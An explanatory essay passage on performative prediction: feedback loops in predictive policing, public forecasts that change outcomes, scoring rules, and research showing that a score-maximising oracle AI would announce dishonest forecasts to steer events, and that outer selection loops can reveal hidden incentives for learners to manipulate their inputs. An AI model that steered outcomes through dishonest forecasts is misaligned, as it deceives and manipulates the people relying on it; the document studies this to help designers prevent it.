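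Another check is to change what patrols discover. Suppose officers in A begin to record minor offences they used to ignore, so a visit to A now produces more records than a visit to B. The drift reverses, though crime has not increased. The urn responds to discoveries, and in the long run it sends the officer where discoveries are most frequent, just as someone trying to maximise them would. This resemblance is not a coincidence, since economists have used similar urns to model how people with limited reasoning learn to play games by repeating what has worked, as Ensign and colleagues note.

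The resemblance breaks down when the urn also includes reports. A dispatcher who wanted as many discoveries as possible would use the reports to identify the busier area and then send the officer there every day. In the Oakland example, the urn instead settles at sending the officer there 60% of the time. It counts residents' reports and officers' discoveries equally, whether or not a patrol produced the record. The urn is therefore tracking the records, and the runaway effect occurs when those records depend on the patrols.

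The rule for assigning patrols matters too. In the urn model, the officer visits each area at least occasionally, but PredPol directs patrols to the boxes with the highest predicted rates. If A starts with ten recorded crimes and B with nine, old records never expire, and the officer always goes to the area with more records, then the officer will always go to A. This happens even if the officer would find crime in A one day in ten and in B every other day. Starting B with eleven records instead would send the officer to B every time. A system seeking discoveries would have a reason to try B when A starts ahead, but this one never does, whatever a patrol would find there.

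The watch-time series, by contrast, converges from every starting point when predictions have little enough influence, and Hardt proves that the effect of the starting point then fades even if viewers' habits keep changing. Such convergence does not show that the system has a goal either. But if a system's end point depends on its starting point, that counts against the explanation that it was seeking that end point.

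### Evidence from real use

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols under PredPol and under ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was usually fairer on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some settings, the loop led to more policing of white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

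Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues in which hot spots appeared after 48 days even though the simulated crimes were spread at random. When Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback, no hot spots formed. But only ten areas received patrols, so it is unclear whether the algorithm or the shortage of officers caused the hot spots.

Field studies have mostly measured separate links in the loop. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes without knowing whether the algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. The forecasts targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which the public usually reports. Arrests in the algorithm's boxes were about double those in the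 analysts' boxes, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same for both sets of boxes in two divisions, and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two sets.

Brantingham and Mohler had also co-written the paper that introduced the algorithm's field trials. The trial's design is a larger limitation, because the two kinds of map alternated at random within the same divisions, so any effect of one day's patrols on the records could later influence both maps. The trial could compare arrests on different days, but it could not isolate a bias that built up over months or show whether the analysts' choices were already biased.

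*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) came closer to measuring how patrols change the data. In November 2019, a large US jurisdiction changed the crime types that PredPol used to choose its boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol. The instructions reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, and weaker evidence suggested that recorded traffic incidents rose too.

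These effects move the next forecast in opposite directions. If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries enter the records and the forecast for that box falls. If patrols lead to more gunshot calls, which PredPol also used in that jurisdiction, the forecast rises. The drop in serious crime was larger, so the loop there may have been self-correcting on balance. A forecast based on traffic offences might have reinforced itself instead. But Jabri had no direct data on where officers went and did not follow the forecasts over successive rounds to see which effect was stronger.

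In Los Angeles, forecasts often had only a weak effect on patrols. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that officers usually spent little time in the predicted areas and seemed to initiate little activity there. Much of the recorded time came from vehicles that were out of service or driving through, though a small share of visits were long or repeated. If officers barely respond to a forecast, it can generate few of the extra records that the simulations assume, but the review also found errors in the location data.

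The broader evidence does not settle whether runaway loops occur in real use. At a National Academies workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London described a review of 161 studies (*Place-Based Predictive Policing*, 2025). Only six were randomised field tests of policing, and they measured outcomes such as crime, injuries and social harm, not whether forecasts drifted as patrols changed the records. Many early programmes have since ended or changed, but police software now commonly includes similar forecasts under other names. To detect a runaway loop, researchers would need to track forecasts, patrols and records together over many rounds, along with a measure of crime that does not depend on where police look.

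## A public forecast that changes the event it predicts

Police forecasts go to one organisation, which decides where to send its officers, but anyone who reads an oracle's public forecast can react to it. A poll that shows a comfortable lead may keep some voters at home, and a warning that a bank is in trouble may lead its customers to withdraw their savings. Suppose an oracle publishes the probability of an event, and its designers later score it on whether the event happened. There may be no forecast that would still be correct once people have reacted to it. Even if there is one, an oracle rewarded for accuracy may not announce it.

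### When a public forecast can be correct

Social scientists debated this long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Herbert Simon replied in 1954 with work on election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied the same year with *The Predictability of Social Events*.

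*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the argument they share. Let P be the published prediction and R(P) the outcome after people have heard it. The prediction is correct if P = R(P). If R is continuous and its values stay within fixed limits, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such P exists.

For a single probability, a correct forecast exists if the true probability changes smoothly as the announced one rises from 0% to 100%. The true probability can't be lower than an announcement of 0% or higher than an announcement of 100%, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. This holds even when the forecast is self-negating. For example, if announcing 0% leads to a true probability of 80%, announcing 100% leads to 30%, and the response follows a straight line between them, a forecast of about 53% is correct.

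A sudden jump in the response can remove the meeting point, as in the earlier example, where the outcome flips at a cutoff of one half. Vote counts also change in jumps because the number of voters is finite, so continuity is only an approximation in Simon's case.

A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

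Perdomo's method doesn't require knowing R. A learning algorithm forecasts over many rounds, correcting for its past errors, and the forecaster then publishes predictions from a randomly chosen round. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The method works even if the public's response has jumps, and the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

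Perdomo proves that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have the highest squared error of all the forecasters being compared. For instance, if the public made any announced probability come true, a forecast of 50% would be correct, but so would 0% or 100%, which would leave no uncertainty about the outcome.

A correct forecast can also do harm. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who warn that a low credit score raises a person's borrowing costs and so makes insolvency more likely. If the person then becomes insolvent, the score looks accurate partly because it helped cause the insolvency.

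### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is q can't expect a better score by announcing anything other than q. It is *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a worse expected score.

Squared error is strictly proper. If the forecaster announces f, the error is (1 − f)² when the event happens and f² when it doesn't. The expected error is therefore

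q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (f − q)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50% and zero when q is 0% or 100%. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster controls only the inaccuracy and does best by announcing q. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Developers use the same quantity to train language models.

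Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper. If the forecast does affect the event, the forecaster can also reduce the error by making the event more predictable. The *performative optimum* is the forecast with the lowest expected error, including the forecast's own effect on the event, and it need not be correct.

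### A forecast of a medicine shortage

Suppose an oracle publishes a forecast f of the probability that pharmacies will run out of a fever medicine this winter. Some people stock up when they read a high forecast, so the true probability is q = 0.2 + 0.5f.

If the designers start at 0% and refit the forecast to the observed frequency of shortages, it goes to 20%, 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and approaches 40%. At 40% the forecast is correct, and its expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. But other forecasts have a lower error:

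| Announced probability | True probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Putting q = 0.2 + 0.5f into the formula for the expected error gives 0.2 + 0.1f, which is lowest when the forecast is 0%. An oracle that steers for accuracy would therefore announce 0%. If it understands how the public reacts, it knows that the true probability is then 20%, so the announcement is dishonest.

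In this case the lie happens to be useful, since it cuts the risk of a shortage from 40% to 20%. With slightly different numbers, it would do harm. If q = 0.3 + 0.5f, the correct forecast is 60% and the expected error is 0.3 − 0.1f, so the steering oracle announces 100% and the probability of a shortage rises to 80%. Squared error measures only the accuracy of the forecast, not whether people can get the medicine, and a near-certain shortage is as predictable as a near-certain supply.

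In the watch-time example that settled at 4 minutes, we couldn't tell from the final prediction whether retraining or steering had produced it, as long as predictions changed average viewing time without making it less variable. But when the event is yes-or-no, changing its probability usually changes its unpredictability too. A forecast that stayed at 0% while shortages came one winter in five would be good evidence that something other than plain retraining had produced it.

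In the medicine example, the forecast strongly influences the outcome. Weaker influence leaves less room for dishonesty. Perdomo and colleagues, in the 2020 paper that introduced stable points, use a biased coin to compare the stable forecast with the performative optimum. Suppose the probability of heads is 1/2 + μ when the forecast is 1/2, and rises by ε times any increase in the forecast. The stable forecast is then 1/2 + μ/(1 − ε), and the performative optimum is 1/2 + μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.08 and ε is 0.2, retraining settles at a correct 60%. A steering forecaster would announce about 63%, and the true probability would then be about 61%.

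They also prove a general bound of 2Lε/γ on the distance between a stable point and a performative optimum. Here ε and γ are the sensitivity and strong convexity from the condition for retraining to converge, and L limits how fast the error can change when the data change. In the medicine example, L is 1, ε is 0.5 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. A bound of 0.5 is too wide to be very informative about a probability, which can only range from 0 to 1. If the forecast had a tenth of the influence, so that ε was 0.05, the two forecasts would have to be within five percentage points of each other.

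### Looking for a better scoring rule

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined whether some other scoring rule would make honesty the best strategy even when forecasts affect outcomes, with people who might use an oracle AI in mind. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after taking the effect of announcing it into account. Several forecasts can meet this definition. In their example of a newspaper's AI that predicts the probability of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published.

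They prove that no strictly proper rule always favours the honest forecast. The proof starts with a public whose reaction makes the true probability match any forecast, so every forecast is honest. Under any strictly proper rule, some of these forecasts have better expected scores than others. Now suppose the public's reaction moves the true probability very slightly towards one of the lower-scoring forecasts. That forecast is now the only honest one, but the change is so small that a forecast that scored clearly better before still scores better.

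When a public forecast changes the event it predicts, the honest forecast is usually not optimal. For a public response drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, there is zero probability that a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both honest and optimal. Near an honest forecast, the penalty for a lie grows with the square of the lie, but the gain from shifting the event grows in direct proportion to it, so a small enough lie almost always improves the forecaster's score.

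The gap between the announced and true probabilities depends on the scoring rule. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the gap is at most the strength of the announcement's influence times the announcement's distance from 50%. In the medicine example, an announcement of 0% allows a gap of up to 25 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, so under it the steering oracle would announce about 18% when the true probability was 29%.

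For yes-or-no events, designers who know a limit on the forecast's influence can make the gap as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues do this by making the stakes grow exponentially with the announced probability. For example, such a rule could score the forecast e^(50f) × (1.02 − f) if the shortage happens and e^(50f) × (0.02 − f) if it doesn't. The oracle would then score highest by announcing 42%, and the true probability would be 41%.

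The drawback is that the rule barely penalizes some errors. It penalizes the same small misstatement over 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is near two thirds as when it is near one half. An AI trained on such scores might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with a similarly tight guarantee, the penalties vary exponentially. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence.

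They also simulated squared-error forecasts of events with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear responses and got results for 948. The optimal forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, about the same as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The error depended more on where the honest forecast lay than on how strongly forecasts influenced outcomes. Real public responses may be neither linear nor random, so these results indicate only that sizeable errors are possible without contrived responses.

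### Which training procedures lead to steering

These results concern a forecaster that already chooses its announcement to get the best score. Whether training produces one depends on how it adjusts the forecast. In the medicine example, the slope of the expected error has two parts:

2(f − q) + 0.5(1 − 2f)

The term 2(f − q) is the effect of changing the forecast while the probability of a shortage stays fixed. The term 0.5(1 − 2f) is the effect of the public's reaction to that change. At a forecast of 40%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.1. Training that follows only the first term stops at 40%, while training that follows the sum of both keeps lowering the forecast until it reaches 0%.

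Programmers can use a *stop-gradient* to leave the forecast's effect on the outcome, through the public's response, out of training. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust the model. Ordinary training on observed outcomes leaves this effect out even without the instruction. After each winter, the record contains a 1 for a shortage or a 0 for none, and training moves the forecast a little towards that number. The adjustment treats the number as fixed, so it does not account for how a different forecast would have changed it.

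Other methods do pick up that information. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system can try out various forecasts and repeat those that scored well. Each score already reflects the public's reaction to that particular forecast, so the method favours 0% even if nobody has modelled the public. Oesterheld and colleagues sort several procedures in this way:

| Procedure | Where the medicine forecast ends |
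|---|---|
| Refitting to the outcomes that followed the previous forecast | 40% |
| Small adjustments towards each observed outcome | Around 40% |
| A prediction market in which each trader has little weight | Near 40% |
| Trying various forecasts and reinforcing those that scored well | 0% |
| Learning the average score of each possible forecast and choosing the best | 0% |
| Following the whole slope, including the effect through the public | 0% |

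These are the end points if learning succeeds, which it may not. The end point also depends on how the objective is worded. Some learning algorithms aim for low *regret*, the amount by which the best alternative would have outperformed them. Low regret leads to an honest forecast if the designers score the alternatives on the winters that actually happened, but to the performative optimum if they score each alternative on the winters it would have brought about.

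So an oracle trained in the usual way might seem safe from steering. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways it could arise anyway:

- The model may search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Selection may operate alongside ordinary training, as when a company keeps the best of many models or the market rewards the most accurate firm.
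- A model trained only on past events may be put to use where it knows that its forecasts have effects.
- Developers may build future systems by some method other than gradual adjustment along a slope.

Selection acts over a long time scale, while a model that searches could steer within a single answer. A model trained only on past events is the hardest case to check before release. Its training forecasts couldn't affect events that had already happened, so an honest forecaster and one that maximises its score would have given the same answers in training and would first differ after release. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a more hopeful possibility, in which such a model simply looks for a forecast that agrees with its own picture of the world, and so would announce 40%.

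### Making forecasters compete

Asking for conditional forecasts can avoid the problem. A health agency could ask how likely a shortage would be with rationing and how likely without it, instead of just asking how likely a shortage is. If the oracle's answers affect events only through the agency's choice, specifying that choice in the question removes their effect.

But the answers still influence which action the agency takes. Hudson gives an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. A client wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. If the forecaster is honest, the client chooses A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives A only a 20% chance, the client chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The client never takes action A, so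 the false forecast is never checked. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is a single forecaster and the client always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two forecasters both tell the lie about A. The client chooses B, they forecast B equally well, and each gets zero. If one of them switches to the truth, the client chooses A, because it goes by the most favourable forecast for each action. The honest forecaster's own score is −0.69 and the liar's is −0.92, so the honest one ends up 0.22 ahead. Steering the client towards a more predictable action no longer helps a forecaster, because it raises the rival's score by as much.

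Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this contest, the client takes the best action and all forecasters are honest about it. They have less reason to be honest about actions the client rejects, unless the client sometimes chooses at random. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only such zero-sum rules have this property, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

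The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. The client must also describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, so a pessimistic forecast about the food could still lead the professor to order something cheaper. The need for this detail makes the method better suited to an agency with a short list of options than to a forecast that thousands of people read and react to in their own ways.

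Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. To induce steering deliberately, he trained the model on the full gradient, including the forecast's effect on the client's choice. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the actions the client chose, but after early progress its accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply, and the client's gains levelled off at the same point. When models competed for zero-sum scores, accuracy across all actions and the client's results both kept improving.

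In another experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer and compared ways of training the steering out. Blocking the part of the gradient that ran through the client's choice worked about as well as making the model compete against an identical copy of itself, as expected, since the two methods adjust the model in almost the same way. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed the steering faster and more completely. Hudson suspects this is because the client then tried a wider range of actions.

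## A predictor tuned by an outer selection loop

Hudson lists selection that runs alongside ordinary training as one way steering could arise. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very small learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Each learner's training ignored how its outputs would affect later steps. When the researchers added a second process that periodically copied the learners with the best scores, without changing the measure of performance, many of the learners began to give worse immediate answers that made their later tasks easier.

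### Incentives that training can hide

A distributional shift is a change in the data over time. For example, snowfall causes one for a crash-prediction model trained on summer data. In an *auto-induced distributional shift*, the algorithm's behaviour causes the change, as when drivers respond to a traffic forecast by crowding onto the river road. Such shifts can be welcome, since a working collision alert makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicted. Krueger and colleagues are concerned with cases where the algorithm makes the world easier to predict, although its designers wanted it to get better at predicting.

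They use four terms for a learner's incentives:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent.
- The learner *pursues* it if it actually shows the behaviour.

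In the medicine example, the incentive to announce 0% exists under every training procedure. Refitting to past winters hides it, but trying out forecasts and reinforcing the best ones reveals it. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it is too hard to learn which articles drive unpredictable readers away from a news site.

Hiding an incentive can be a sensible precaution, because designers then don't have to foresee every way a system might manipulate people. But engineers may also hide an incentive without knowing it, and then reveal it through a change that seems unrelated to goals.

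### Copying the best of a population

The change that Krueger and colleagues studied most is *population-based training*. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to tune hyperparameters, which are settings that ordinary training leaves alone, such as the size of each training step. It works as follows:

1. Train many models in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters.
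2. After a set number of training steps, score every model.
3. Replace the worst 20% with copies of models from the best 20%, including their weights.
4. Change the hyperparameters slightly at random and resume training.

Ordinary training is the *inner loop*, and scoring and copying form the *outer loop*. The *interval* is the number of inner steps between rounds of selection.

The two loops can optimise different measures. In one experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues, gradient descent trained 32 translation models on its usual objective, while the outer loop selected among them by BLEU, a standard translation score that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly. The BLEU score on new sentences rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

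*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) mathematically analyses very large populations in which training is much faster than selection. The weights settle into an equilibrium that depends on the hyperparameters, and selection compares hyperparameters by their average score at that equilibrium. If one setting is best and selection is strong enough, the population's average hyperparameters move towards it exponentially fast. In the paper's equations, a model's score depends only on its present weights and hyperparameters, whereas in the tests by Krueger and colleagues it also depends on what the model did earlier.

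### A wrong answer that makes the next step easier

In the first test, a learner receives no inputs and repeatedly predicts two numbers. The second number always has mean 0 and variance 1. The first also has mean 0, but its variance depends on the learner's previous prediction. If the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step. Otherwise, its variance is σ².

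For any single step, the best prediction is 0 for both numbers. Predicting c for the second number gives an expected squared error of 1 + c², so a prediction just above 0.5 costs an extra 0.25. At the next step, it saves σ². The bias therefore pays whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. With σ² = 1 and a first number that starts out variable, the expected errors are:

| Step | Predicting 0 and 0 | Predicting 0 and just over 0.5 |
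|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.25 |

Plain gradient descent doesn't find this saving, just as refitting didn't account for the public's reaction in the medicine example. The slope of the current error with respect to c is 2c on average, with no σ² term, so descent moves the prediction towards 0 from either side. Even if an answer happens to benefit the learner, the learner gets no signal connecting the benefit to that answer.

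Selection compares learners' total errors, so it can pick up the connection by accident. Suppose each training step moves a prediction a fifth of the way towards the latest number. The second prediction then varies around 0 with a standard deviation of a third and is above 0.5 about 7% of the time. In a population of 100 learners, about seven have a second prediction above 0.5 at any moment.

Those learners have an advantage even if selection is based on only one step. With σ² = 1, a learner that predicts 0 and 0 has a 20% chance of an error below 0.45. The chance is about 45% for a learner that predicts 0 and just over 0.5 and has already removed the noise from the first number. This learner is therefore more likely to get a score that selection would reward, and when selection copies its weights, it also copies the bias.

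Krueger and colleagues found that plain gradient descent passed the test, while population-based training often failed it when populations were large. Shorter intervals also led to more failures. They attribute the effect of population size to rare learners with unusually good scores, which larger populations are more likely to contain. Short intervals let the outer loop act more often and leave gradient descent less time to undo the bias. If each gradient step closes 2% of the gap to the latest number, a copied prediction of 0.6 shrinks on average to 0.49 after ten steps and to 0.08 after a hundred.

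At first sight, this conflicts with *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025), which found that frequent selection favours short-term gains over long-term results. For example, it favours small training steps, which improve scores at once but leave the models stuck near a mediocre solution. Giving groups within the population different selection intervals led to better long-term results. The slowest group went through selection one fiftieth as often as the fastest.

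The two findings are consistent because the interval between selections affects both which delayed rewards can influence selection and how strong selection is relative to ordinary training. In the two-number test, the reward for the bias comes one step later, so a short interval does little to weaken selection for it. If an answer took months to produce a reward, frequent selection would probably discard the learner before the reward arrived.

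### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test uses reinforcement learning. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate. Here, a single agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
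| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers want an agent that considers only the present reward, so an agent passes the test by defecting. Cooperation here stands for any action whose value lies in how it changes the agent's future situation.

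The inner loop is REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely, set here to ignore later rewards. By itself, it learned to defect. When population-based training was added as an outer loop, agents often learned to cooperate, again mainly in large populations with short intervals.

Cooperation appeared even when selection followed every step and used only that step's reward, so a longer time horizon can't explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favors cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward.

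Their illustration has five agents that all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 1/2, so selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step, the copy gets 1/2, but the original defector gets −1/2. If one continues the calculation, both defectors soon get −1/2 at every step while the other three still get 0. Selection then replaces the defectors with cooperators. Defecting helps an agent only while it can exploit earlier cooperation, so even frequent selection eventually removes it.

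To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues tried two other learners. One used REINFORCE as the outer loop as well and maximised total reward over the interval. It revealed the incentive only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer time horizon was responsible.

The other was Q-learning, which keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. It had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent should defect. But if the agent usually repeats its previous action, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. An occasional defection after cooperation raises the average for defecting. If the agent then defects several times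 in a row, that average falls again, and the agent returns to cooperating.

This happened in 10 of 30 runs, and it persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. In the failing runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. In the others, they ended near −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The agent always learned to defect unless it started in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of defecting for −1/2. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues also found that starting values matter. In *Self-play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, they proved that Q-learners playing against each other learn to cooperate if their initial estimates are optimistic enough.

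### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

In the two-number test, a learner that predicts just over 0.5 still loses the extra 0.25, but the next competing learner to arrive gets the noise-free first number. With σ² = 1, this raises the competitor's expected score by a full point. Selection depends on relative scores, so it now disfavors the bias.

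Krueger and colleagues plot most of the failure rates as curves. In outline, the results for the two tests were:

| Learner | Without swapping | With swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent or REINFORCE, no outer loop | Almost never fails | Not needed |
| Population-based training, 10 to 1,000 learners | Often fails with large populations and short intervals | Close to the level without an outer loop, with one exception |
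| REINFORCE as the outer loop | Fails only if the interval is longer than one step | Much less failure |
| Q-learning, no outer loop | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs | Mostly cooperates in no run |

The exception was the prisoner's dilemma with ten learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping also helps show what the bias was for. It leaves each answer's effect on its environment intact and cuts only the link back to the learner that gave the answer. The bias then mostly disappears, as the mouse's response to the cheese does in the same kind of experiment, whereas the watch-time predictor's response to viewing habits persists.

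The two-number test also resembles the share-price experiment in which only the consequences of an untried answer change. A learner that predicts exactly 0 and 0 gets the same data whether or not a higher prediction would make the first number less noisy. Plain gradient descent therefore stays at 0, as a tracking process should. Population-based training moves away from 0 because random variation produces learners that try higher predictions. It therefore steers, although each learner is just a pair of stored numbers and does nothing that resembles planning. If an engineer froze a biased learner and removed the benefit of the bias, the learner would keep predicting more than 0.5, whereas the combined training process would drop the bias over rounds of selection. The adaptation therefore belongs to the training process.

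Q-learning complicates this picture because its failures occurred within a single run, without any selection among learners. The average reward it records for an action partly reflects conditions that the same action helped create earlier. A rule based only on present reward can therefore favour an action for its later effects, if the learner stays in one environment long enough to encounter them.

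### A simulated news recommender

The third experiment is closer to a real product. A small neural network predicts which of ten types of article a reader will click, and the simulation puts an article in the top position according to those predictions. There are ten types of reader. Two things change after each visit:

- Readers of that type become more likely to return if they are interested in the top article, and less likely if they dislike it.
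- Their interest in that type of article rises a little, because repeated exposure makes stories seem more believable.

The first change alters who visits, and the second alters what they click. Both happen under any recommender, so the question is whether selection makes them larger.

One visit can raise a type's loyalty score by only up to 0.03, but these changes can add up quickly. If one type gained the full amount on 100 visits while the others stayed equal, its share of visits would grow from 10% to 69%. In the simulations, one type of reader usually took over the whole site within a few hundred steps.

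Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection copied weights but did not tune hyperparameters. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. The readership and readers' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

Greater accuracy alone could have caused some of this, since readers return when they are shown what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those from the selected populations had caused larger shifts above about 60% accuracy, but smaller ones at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The pattern held across settings as long as the readership started roughly even and changed faster than readers' interests did.

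Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift in the selected populations, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment. In the earlier tests, all copies followed the same rules and the best behaviour was the same in each. Here, the sites' audiences diverge until one site may have mostly sports readers and another mostly politics readers, so a recommender that fits one site does badly on the next.

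The failure also weakens the evidence that selection rewarded recommenders for changing their own readers. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, no recommender could return to a site before the next round, so its influence on readers mostly helped its rivals. If selection had favoured recommenders for that influence, swapping should have reduced the extra shift. Perhaps some of the shift came from faster learning or from the copying itself. The two simpler tests are better evidence that selection can produce steering.

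### How far the toy results carry

Krueger and colleagues built all three environments so that influence was possible. In the first two, it was easy to discover and brought a benefit one step later, and the learners had one or two adjustable numbers. The settings that produced most failures also differ from ordinary practice. Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 and, for translation models, waited 2,000 training steps between rounds of selection. They chose intervals long enough for gradient descent to make substantial progress, which would also give it time to remove a bias that raised the present error.

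A bias that doesn't reduce the accuracy of current predictions would be harder to remove. Large networks can often fit the same data equally well in many ways, and nothing in gradient descent favours the one with the least influence on later data. Selection could then favour the most useful influence even at long intervals. The two-number test doesn't cover this case, because its bias always reduces accuracy.

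No one seems to have published a large-scale repetition of these tests by late 2026, but *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how the same kind of selection could arise without population-based training. The paper compares two ways of choosing between language models. A company can test both on the same prompts, or run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one model or the other and measures success on whatever they ask.

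In Li's worked example, users start with a routine email and try a harder one only if the first draft is excellent. Both models write a usable routine email 90% of the time. The better model succeeds on 70% of hard emails and the weaker one on 30%. But the better model also writes far more excellent first drafts, so it gets 80 hard requests for every 10 that the weaker one gets. Over two rounds, its average success rate is 81.1%, against 86.7% for the weaker model, so a company that trusted the A/B test would keep the weaker one.

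Li splits the result of such a test into two parts, one from the difference in performance on the same prompts and another from the change in prompts, much as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a predictor's error into learning and steering. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how often real A/B tests go wrong.

Some current safety proposals depend on keeping training short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that rewards an agent for the immediate result of each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training then gives the agent no reason to adopt an opaque strategy whose benefits come only later. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest checking the outer loop of such a design too. If developers trained several agents this way and kept the one with the best long-term results, they could select for the strategies that the inner loop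 was meant to exclude.

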